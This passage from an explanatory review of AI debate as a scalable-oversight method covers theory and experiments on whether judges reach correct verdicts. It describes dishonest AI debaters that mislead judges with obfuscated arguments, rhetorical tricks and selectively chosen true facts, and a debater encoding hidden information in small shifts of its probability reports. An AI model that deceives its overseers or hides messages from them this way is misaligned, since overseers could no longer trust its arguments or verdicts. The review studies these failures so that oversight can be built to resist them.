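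Some conclusions rest on many pieces of evidence, each too weak to settle the matter alone. A debater can summarise them and let the opponent attack any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the pieces can be added together, as counts of primes can, but it may not work when they interact.

The debaters must be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Developers can match their strength by using one model for both roles. In later online comments, Irving wrote that any guarantee of this kind requires Bob to know what Alice knows. Training must also reach good play and stay there. Two models that have become honest might forget how to expose lies, and lying would then win debates again.

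Irving also pointed out that debate only speeds up a larger process, in which people would examine every branch. If people's judgements of the branches are biased, that process can reach the wrong answer, and a perfect debate will reach the same wrong answer faster. His example is people's optimism that new safety schemes will work.

### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics problems that were hard for the judges. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters made a vague statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The new rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had continued. Because the debaters were people, a teammate played the copy.

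Researchers found no fix for obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither the opponent nor the judge can locate with the effort available. The honest debater can lose to such an argument even if both debaters know its conclusion is false.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose Alice says it is prime. A number that isn't prime must have a factor no larger than its square root, so she claims there is none up to some number X and none between X and the square root. Bob knows one of these claims is false, but not which. If he could always tell, he could find the factor by halving the range about a thousand times, but neither debater can factor a number this large. Bob could recount any range in the debate about counting primes, but here he can only guess which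 claim is false.

A dishonest debater can also use the opposite trick against an honest argument. If Alice gives a long, correct proof that the quick test works, a dishonest Bob can say that it must contain an error, though he can't say where. In both debates, the judge sees a long argument, with one debater defending it and the other disputing it, and almost every step she checks is sound.

Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might learn to distrust the RSA argument because it looks so different from the honest one, but they saw no such difference in the physics debates. They also described how to construct these arguments. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. She can split each of them in the same way, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds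 there are 1,024 claims and still only one is false, so checking one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only arguments that the debaters could check in full. In complexity terms, the class of problems debate can solve shrinks from PSPACE to MA, the problems whose solutions can be written out in full and verified by a fast checker that may use randomness. That would exclude much of what experts know. Thousands of earlier patients may justify a doctor's 90% confidence in a diagnosis, even if the doctor can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

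Amplification has the same problem. A person may split a question into subquestions the model cannot answer, and nobody can tell that split from a good one without examining the whole tree of subquestions.

It is less clear how often trained models would argue like this. The evidence comes from a small set of physics questions, and Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. Irving has written that later experiments had too little statistical power to detect the problem, so it is not reassuring that they did not reveal it.

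### Writing the whole argument out

One answer, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), is to require Alice to write out her full reasoning in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob reads all of it and names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge rules only on that step. Bob can predict how a person would judge any single step, so he can find an error by checking the steps in order.

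The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. If solving the problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with *T*. In the 2023 version of the paper, the same guarantee takes the form of a game in which the debater arguing for the correct answer can always get the higher expected payoff.

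For a legal contract, a person would read a small, fixed number of sentences instead of the whole document. This number is realistic if people always give the same answer to the same question. A second version of the protocol, set out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), allows judgements to vary. In this version, the judge settles a dispute by averaging 192*d*² log 100 samples, where *d* is at least 150 times a measure of how strongly the result reacts to small errors. If that measure is 1, the judge needs about 20 million samples. The theorem shows that this number stays the same for longer tasks, but nobody could run the protocol as written with people.

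The main drawback is the extra work for Alice. A model that writes software, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. Some arguments are far too long to write down, and the original debate game was attractive because nobody had to write them out.

### Letting the opponent be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a paper first released in 2025, let Alice keep most of her argument implicit by giving Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the false subclaim. Each round works as follows:

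1. Alice, the prover, splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for which of them are true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim. Alice earns a reward if Bob's next estimates, or the human judgement at the end, show that she was right about the error.

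In the RSA debate, Bob can now say that exactly one of Alice's two claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This honestly reports what he knows, and it implies that the number isn't prime. Alice can gain only by naming the claim for which his 50% is too high, but she can't identify it either, so an argument whose flaw nobody can find no longer helps her.

A dishonest Bob can misuse this freedom against a true argument. If Alice's conclusion holds only when all 100 of its subclaims are true, Bob can claim that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives each subclaim a 1% chance of being false, which is nearly right, but together his claims imply that the conclusion is certainly wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require true arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is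 wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all 100 subclaims has ρ = 100, whereas one that survives many errors has a small ρ.

The protocol needs stability only so that true arguments can win. If Alice presents an unstable argument, the protocol tends to reject it whether or not it is true, which makes the protocol safer but less useful. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a proof-checking language, and keep this kind of debate for fuzzier claims.

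The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. It assumes that Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then adapts to it, so the researchers recommend several training updates to Bob for each update to Alice. The bound on Bob's effort contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims. With ten subclaims, this factor alone exceeds a billion. The proof constructs a suitable Bob using the true answers, so it does not show that training would find him. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the earlier preprint's main theorem, which came from the definition of stability.

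### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob checks whether a few errors would make Alice's argument fail, and if they wouldn't, he picks one of her subclaims at random for further debate. He no longer has to estimate anything.

In their example, Alice is an AI agent doing social science, and she claims that a statistical assumption is justified. Everyone agrees to accept it if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If her conclusion is false, at most half of them really do, so at least one sixth of all the papers are ones she has misreported. These are among the two thirds she counted as support, so a random check of one of those papers catches a false report with probability

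(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

Now suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 50 support her. One misreported paper would make her conclusion false, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The rules let him object that her argument is too sensitive, and if he does, she loses. The table shows how quickly the chance of catching her falls as her claimed majority shrinks.

| Papers Alice counts as support, out of 99 | Fewest false reports if her conclusion is wrong | Chance that one random check finds one | Sensitivity |
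|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The last column is the fractional block sensitivity, which extends this reasoning to rules other than majority voting. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that every set of subclaims whose errors would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition. With 66 supporting papers, it takes 17 errors to overturn the conclusion, so each of these papers gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50, one error is enough, so each gets a weight of 1 and the total is 50.

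Bob then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If the sensitivity is at most ρ, he picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. Sensitivity is the same measure as stability in prover-estimator debate, so an argument with sensitivity ρ is also ρ-stable.

Whether a paper is correct may itself depend on 99 pieces of evidence, and each of those on 99 more. With three levels, there are 99³, or 970,299, branches to check. A run of the debate follows one branch and ends with a single human judgement. If every level has a sensitivity of 4, a run catches a false conclusion with probability at least 1/4³, or 1/64. Bob therefore needs on the order of 64 runs, or about 190 for a 95% chance of catching it. This is far fewer than checking every branch, but the number of runs still grows fourfold with each level, and at ten levels it is on the order of 4¹⁰, or more than a million.

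Alice gains nothing by hiding the flaw from Bob, because he doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. The RSA argument fails under these rules if there are few levels. To get from the whole range to single numbers in a few levels, Alice would have to split the range into an astronomical number of intervals, all of which must be free of factors, and Bob would object. For an honest debater, telling the truth is the best strategy on every question and against any opponent. This is a stronger result than the guarantee of prover-estimator debate, which holds only on average.

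A drawback is that some true conclusions cannot win. If the literature really is split 50 to 49, an honest Alice has no acceptable way to use the majority rule. Li and colleagues find this reasonable, because people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many fuzzy judgements all being right. The protocol also relies on the rule without testing it. In 1880, a rule that followed the majority of physics papers would probably have supported the luminiferous aether, even if both sides debated honestly.

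### What black-box human judgement excludes

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better under the same conditions. The limit applies even to a checker who sees the whole tree of subclaims and has an honest Bob to help. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the tree has *d* levels, some set of changed answers would reverse the conclusion, but a checker who obtains *m* judgements, including those that Bob predicts for himself, has at most an *m*/ρᵈ chance of looking at any of them. To be right at least 90% of the time whichever set of answers is true, the checker needs at least 0.8 × ρᵈ judgements, which means 52 when ρ = 4 and the tree has three levels.

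This proof treats human judgement as a black box. The debaters and the checker can submit any question and receive a verdict, but they cannot see how the person reached it or infer her answer to one question from her answers to others. If people's verdicts followed a known pattern, a few might reveal the rest, and the lower bound would no longer apply. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, but they think a weaker assumption about it might still lead to better protocols.

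The black box, a person whose verdicts nobody can write down as code, is also the usual reason for having a second debater. In an interactive proof, one powerful but untrusted prover convinces a weak checker by answering its questions. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that one prover can be enough for every problem in PSPACE. But the theorem's proof requires the checker to know the exact program behind the problem, so the proof fails if the program has to consult such a person.

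### Doing without the second debater

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which must be truthful, and look for cases in which one prover is enough. One prover cannot be enough in every case because, as they explain, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that if a result depends on every one of many unpredictable answers, the checker has to verify them all.

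Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the problem to two cases. In the first, the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. The checker can then test only a sample of the answers. In the most efficient version, the sample size grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, so a result that survives errors in 5% of the answers needs about 20 checks. In the second case, the answers come from a low-degree polynomial, a kind of formula whose values constrain one another so tightly that one query is enough. Any database can be converted into this form, but no one knows how to convert a person's judgement.

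Robustness is closely related to low sensitivity, so arguments must still survive a few errors even without a second debater. Chen and colleagues also need the whole computation to be specified in advance, while Li and colleagues let Alice choose her subclaims during the debate. To make a task robust, Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer, which helps with careless mistakes but not with errors that everyone shares.

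In these proofs, the human's answers define what is correct. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead treats the person as a checker who makes mistakes. She asks a model for details that support its claim and checks them one at a time. She accepts the claim after enough checks pass and rejects it as soon as one fails. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies. For example, to test whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts, she can check one of its *J* requirements at random, which exposes a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/*J*.

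More checks make a false claim less likely to pass, but they also make a true claim more likely to fail by mistake. If each check has a 1/4 chance of exposing a false claim, eleven checks reduce its chance of passing to about 4%. But a person who wrongly fails a true claim on 2% of checks would reject it about 20% of the time over the same eleven checks. Zhang and colleagues have not measured such error rates in people, since their simulations used language models in both roles.

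### True arguments with a hidden purpose

These guarantees all concern the verdict. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can usually win with many different true arguments, and can choose among them to serve another purpose. Suppose Bob has correctly objected that the water report compares old plants with new ones. He could illustrate this with any of a dozen plants, and he picks three built by the same company, all of which have had breakdowns. The official reaches the right verdict on the report, but also forms a poor opinion of the company, which nobody asked the debaters to assess.

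Barnes and Christiano's rule against misleading implications let a debater challenge whether the opponent's true statements supported the answer. That rule would not help here, because Bob's examples do support his answer and the harm lies outside the question.

Holland and colleagues analysed this mathematically in the version of doubly-efficient debate that allows for varying judgements. Alice must report a probability at each step, and the judge tolerates small errors. She can therefore shift her reports slightly to convey information about an unrelated matter, with little effect on her chance of winning. Each shift carries very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

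This proves only that the opportunity exists. The analysis measures how much information the transcript carries, and a human judge might not notice that information, let alone change her mind because of it. Holland and colleagues propose that Bob also check groups of consecutive rounds for errors that keep leaning the same way. This makes a steady bias harder to sustain but gives the judge more work. It also limits only the strategy they studied, so it would not stop Bob from choosing those three plants.

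## Does watching a debate help a judge decide correctly?

The theorems describe ideal debaters and a judge who never misapplies the rules. Researchers have also staged debates with ordinary people and existing language models to test whether reading one helps a real judge decide better. The debaters were people or prompted models, none of them trained to win, and they mostly argued in free prose instead of following the theory's strict protocols. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines that format. The results depend heavily on whether the debaters can read something the judge cannot.

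### When only the debaters have read the text

The first experiments with people found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one convincing argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the full text were no more accurate when they saw both arguments. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well as people who saw no arguments.

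Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, then got a positive result with the same kind of question and a much more interactive debate. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not see. In each round a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions, and after every round either stopped or accepted a small penalty to continue. In the consultancy baseline, the single consultant had twice as much space per round.

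Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. The researchers estimated the best achievable score at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

The judges' confidence differed even more than their accuracy. Each judge reported a probability *p* for the correct answer and scored

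log₂ *p* − 0.05 × (number of times she continued).

A judge who stops immediately and reports 50% scores −1. A judge who always reports 95% and is right 74% of the time averages 0.74 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.26 × log₂ 0.05, or about −1.18, because the scoring heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The actual judges averaged −0.89 in debate and −1.24 in consultancy. Consultancy judges usually picked the right answer, but they were overconfident and lost points for extra rounds, so they would have scored better by reporting 50% at the start.

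The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing, with judges right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy. This seems to be because GPT-4 argued so unconvincingly for wrong answers that an opponent could add little. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, whereas judges facing GPT-4 were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues conclude that debate should become more useful as models get better at arguing for falsehoods. That is plausible, but the figures for GPT-4 did not differ significantly from either human figure, so the evidence for this trend is weak.

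The main result is also tentative. The ten-point difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), and the researchers added consultancy partway through the experiment, when the mix of debaters had changed. It is unclear why this experiment succeeded where the two earlier ones failed. Practised debaters and feedback after every debate probably both helped. Live questioning may have mattered less, since Elasky and colleagues found in preliminary tests with AI judges that letting the judge ask questions did not significantly affect accuracy.

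*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* again had models argue about stories hidden from the judges, with better results. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and their accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael credits careful prompting with finally getting models to debate and persuade well, which would explain why GPT-4 had done so badly in his own experiment. He considers the link between persuasiveness and accuracy exactly what scalable oversight needs, because making debaters better at winning also made the verdicts more truthful.

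### A little fact-checking, and a little rhetoric

Judges benefit from verified quotations, but an April 2026 experiment found that checking other claims made their decisions worse. Llama models debated 106 questions about three invented worlds. The debaters had a page-long description of the world, and the judge could ask another model a few yes-or-no questions about it. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

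| Questions the judge could ask | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger judge (70 billion parameters) | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Smaller judge (8 billion parameters) | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

The larger judge mostly went wrong after a misleading "no" from the checking model. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the party had paid but did not mention a dispute, and the checking model answered "no", which made the honest debater appear to be lying. A better checking model might well prevent this. The smaller judge had a deeper problem, because it tended to check a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trust the rest of that debater's argument.

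With 20 questions, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates, so the harm came from checking too little. But the same judge was right 98% of the time when it had no information about the worlds and could check nothing, which suggests that these lies were easy to recognise. The experiment shows how partial checking can mislead a judge, but not how often it would with more skilful liars.

Rhetorical tricks can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about who was guilty in a detective story they had not seen. In most of the debates, one side relied on logical fallacies, used jargon, padded its argument, or exploited people's tendency to stick with what they hear first. Both sides were told not to invent facts. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that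 used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. There were too few data to confirm the effect of any single trick.

Two features of the design probably make the effect larger than it would be in a real debate. First, the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had shifted the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. Second, they rewrote one side's speeches to add the trick but left the other side's unchanged. The opponent therefore never got to point out a fallacy or translate the jargon, even though exposing tricks is an opponent's main job. People who correctly identified the side using a trick chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so an opponent who named the trick might have removed much of its effect.

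Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. The difference may come from the stories rather than the speaking order. There were only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two, which may have been easier to solve. The two figures average 52%, so judges who watched these debates did little better than guessing overall.

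### When the judge can see everything

Most of debate's advantage goes away when the judge has the same material as the debaters. In that setting, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that judges were still more accurate with debate than with consultancy in which the researchers assigned the consultant's answer, but not reliably more accurate than when they answered alone. Debate could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or was the same model. Judges did become more accurate as the debaters became more capable. The researchers also suggest that AI judges may be at a disadvantage because their training includes many direct questions but few debates to judge.

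*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) varied the capability of both judges and debaters in debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them, as one would expect when each debater defending a false answer faces an equally capable opponent. This result is reassuring if the opponent really does argue against the false answer, which the experiment assumed.

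Elasky and colleagues (2026) studied when debate helps the judge. In their debates, a proposer solves a problem and a critic then decides whether it agrees. Both may speak again before a weaker judge rules on whether the solution is correct. They tested this on programming contests and coloured-grid puzzles, using five pairs of models. Debate raised the judge's macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores on right and wrong answers) by 7 to 16 points over consultancy with three of the pairs, and made no difference with the other two.

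The gain came mainly from catching wrong solutions, and accepting those is the error that matters most in training. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected hardly changed. A proposer's defence of its own work makes the judge more willing to agree, whether the work is good or bad. The critic gives the judge a reason to refuse, such as an input on which the program fails.

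To test whether debate helps only because the judge hears more argument, Elasky and colleagues also gave the judge two independent consultants on the programming problems. The judge still did worse than with debate, so the benefit came from hearing a model that might disagree.

### What the critic has to know, and what the judge has to do

The pairs that succeeded were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge worked through the critic's objections itself.

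Whether debate helped depended on how much better the critic was at checking solutions than the judge was alone. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was at most 0.7 points better, so the judge had little or nothing to gain from listening to it. It was not enough for checking to be easier than solving, because every model in the experiment was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those in the unsuccessful pairs.

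To measure the judge's contribution, the researchers reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts and noted how often the judge had done its own derivation. In the successful pairs, judges did so in 78–100% of cases, whatever the format. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, which used OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, the rate fell from 67–82% in consultancy to 16–31% in debate. When a critic was present, the judge often summarised what each side had said instead of doing its own derivation.

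This is only a promising hypothesis, because it rests on five pairs. Both conditions held in the same three pairs and failed in the same two, so the experiment cannot show whether either condition is enough on its own. The gain also depended on the wording of the judging prompt. For the successful pair on programming problems, it was 14.0 points with the main prompt and 7.3 with a simpler one.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 paper by the same researchers (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), adds mathematics problems. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 in four formats. "Answer only" means the judge saw the solution without any argument, and "one critique" means debate without rebuttals.

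| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
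| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The last two columns are nearly the same for the pairs in which debate helped most. In the May experiments, verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed in 94–99% of cases for the successful pairs. A developer who only wants a verdict can therefore ask for one critique and skip the rebuttals, although they might still be useful for training the debaters.

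The mathematics results also depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Elasky and colleagues count the gpt-oss pair as a success there because debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points, but the judge did just as well when it saw only the solution. In mathematics, the proposer's defence made every judge worse, and for this pair debate only made up for that loss. For the larger Qwen pair, debate's gain was 15.5 points over consultancy but only 4.9 over seeing only the solution. The gains on grid puzzles hold up against either baseline.

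A commenter on the June article worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, because random verdicts score higher on it when they are evenly split between approval and rejection, and consultancy pushes a judge towards approval. The researchers checked this for the larger Qwen pair on programming problems. Random judges that approved as often as the real ones would have scored only about one point apart, while the actual gap was 14 points. Debate also improved plain accuracy, so the gains are real, but they are smaller on that measure, at about 11 points on the grid puzzles and 7.6 for that Qwen pair.

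The same commenter objected that this wasn't really debate, because a critic that may agree with the proposer is closer to a helper for the grader than to an adversary, and the theory of debate is about adversaries. Elasky and colleagues accept that their format is collaborative and plan to test a competitive version. Until they do, their results are better evidence for critics than for debate.

Another of their findings suggests that the judge contributes less than it seems to. On programming problems, the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall (roughly, the share of cases it classified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong, even though it appeared to do its own derivation nearly every time. Part of the drop is probably because the critic fails on harder problems, but the researchers suspect that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping".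 In the successful pairs, judges also ended up within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. If judges do no more than match the critic, a developer could use the critic's verdict directly and lose almost nothing. A judge is useful mainly when the critic is wrong, and this judge did badly in those cases.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate with judges who already held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs. They judged 121 claims about COVID-19, using labels that experts had checked against journal articles as the correct answers. Debate helped these judges more than consultancy did.

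*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment of this kind, with 507 people across five conditions. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. For instance, a participant who believed that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed would be inclined to accept that American policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market. About half the participants began with the true general belief and half with the false one. They chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

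Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a significant improvement. After a consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, and people became more confident without becoming more accurate. But the debate group happened to start ten points lower, below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its rise may be a return to the average. Its final score was about nine points higher than the consultancy group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance with roughly a hundred people per condition.

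People who were more confident after the debate were more often right. In the pooled debate and deliberation data, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75.0% of those where the judge reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident. An overseer could accept those and send the rest for closer review, though a 25% error rate would still be too high for most purposes.

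AI judges that had received no particular belief gave mixed results with the same debates.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
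| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these models could already answer correctly without a debate, so a debate could add little and might make them less accurate. The comparison with people is therefore unfair, because people began by guessing. To create room for improvement, Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief. With these instructions, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% but did not improve Claude Sonnet 4's. The same debates moved both groups of Claude judges further towards the beliefs they started with, so accuracy rose slightly among those with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with false beliefs.

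It is hard to know whether this applies to real beliefs. The judge had instructions to answer from its assigned perspective, but to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong reasons. A judge that stuck to a false belief may just have been following the first instruction. In the COVID-19 study, which used similar methods, AI judges with assigned personas outperformed both people and AI judges without personas. This is another reason to doubt that an assigned belief works like a person's own.

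### Panels of judges

Several unreliable judges might do better together than one, provided their errors differ. Carro and colleagues tested this by combining people's verdicts into group votes. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result in the human experiments.

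Little of this improvement came from voting, though. Individual verdicts from the same pool were already right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so majority voting added about one point and weighting by confidence added about four. Talking the debate over for three to ten minutes did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges tended to give in to the majority. Without a consensus rule, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. With a consensus rule, the rates were 53.8% and 5.1%. Lone judges were also more likely to abandon a correct answer than to adopt one. In three-judge panels without a consensus rule, a lone judge with the right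 belief abandoned the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong belief adopted it 17.7% of the time.

In panels that mixed models from different companies, by contrast, the mistaken minority gave way more often, and discussion among seven judges raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Panels of seven copies of one model gained nothing from discussion and were no more accurate than panels of three. This fits the arithmetic of voting, since extra voters cannot remove an error they all share. But the judges in the mixed panels also had personas of different ages and backgrounds, so the experiment doesn't show whether mixing the models or varying the personas produced the benefit. The researchers did not test mixed panels with voting, the method that worked best for people.

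### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the kind of help the judge needs. A judge who hasn't read the story only needs facts, but a judge checking a program needs skill, so a critic helps that judge only if it has more of the skill and can convey it. The science questions fall between these cases. Nobody hid a text from the judges, but most of the people didn't know the facts, while most of the models did. Carro and colleagues prefer this explanation for the gap between the human and model judges.

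The choice of baseline explains some of the remaining differences between studies. Consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant is assigned an answer, and even a consultant defending its own answer can leave the judge less accurate than no argument at all. Studies that compare debate with an unaided judge tend to report smaller gains.

The effect of the judge's ability is harder to explain. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge. Gemma-3-4B would then be too weak to follow the arguments, and Claude Sonnet 4 too close to the debaters in ability to learn from them. But GPT-5.2, also a strong model, gained from debate, and so did people, who presumably differ most from the debaters. The gap in ability alone does not predict these results, but the experiment is a weak test of the idea because it did not vary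 the gap directly and people differ from models in much more than ability.

It is also unclear how long a debate should be. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no difference, but Michael and colleagues found that in 25% of the debates their judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story, which another round might have brought out. Later rounds may matter more when the judge cannot see the text, because debaters can use them to introduce new quotations.

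Michael and colleagues point out that the dishonest debaters may also have missed a winning strategy, in which case the judges' accuracy would partly reflect those debaters' lack of skill. They argue that the way to find out is to train debaters hard enough to discover such a strategy if one exists.

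## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

A debate format can help a judge decide a single case and still fail as a way of training models. In the experiments so far, the judge saw whatever arguments the debaters happened to produce. Over thousands of steps, training reinforces the arguments that convinced the judge, so a trick that first appears in one answer in fifty can end up in nearly all of them. The critic is learning too, and it may get better at exposing the solver's tricks or at tricking the judge.

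Training also changes the purpose of the debate, which is now only a way to reward better answers. In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues keep only the solver's first response once training ends. The judge can therefore be wrong fairly often, as long as its verdicts favour correct answers over wrong ones on average.

### An early gain on reading comprehension

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear success. Two copies of a small Llama model argued for opposite answers to questions about a story, and the judge saw only the parts of the story they quoted. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo on human verdicts to serve as the judge, because the ordinary version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. They compared pairs of speeches for the same side and trained the debater to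 prefer the one that left the judge more confident in that side.

The judge's accuracy was about four percentage points higher after the models were trained to win debates. Training a consultant to persuade the judge produced no such gain. But the judge did nearly as well as with debate when two consultants argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Much of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore seems to have come from the judge hearing a case for each answer, and less from rebuttal.

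Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater a side, so one always had to defend a wrong answer. Their experiment could show that the judge chose better, but not that learning to win debates improves a model's own answers.

### One model as solver and critic

Kenton and colleagues tested that directly in August 2026, in the mathematics experiment described earlier. A single model learned to play both solver and critic before the same smaller judge, in the following steps:

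1. The solver reads a competition-style mathematics problem, reasons in private and writes out a solution.
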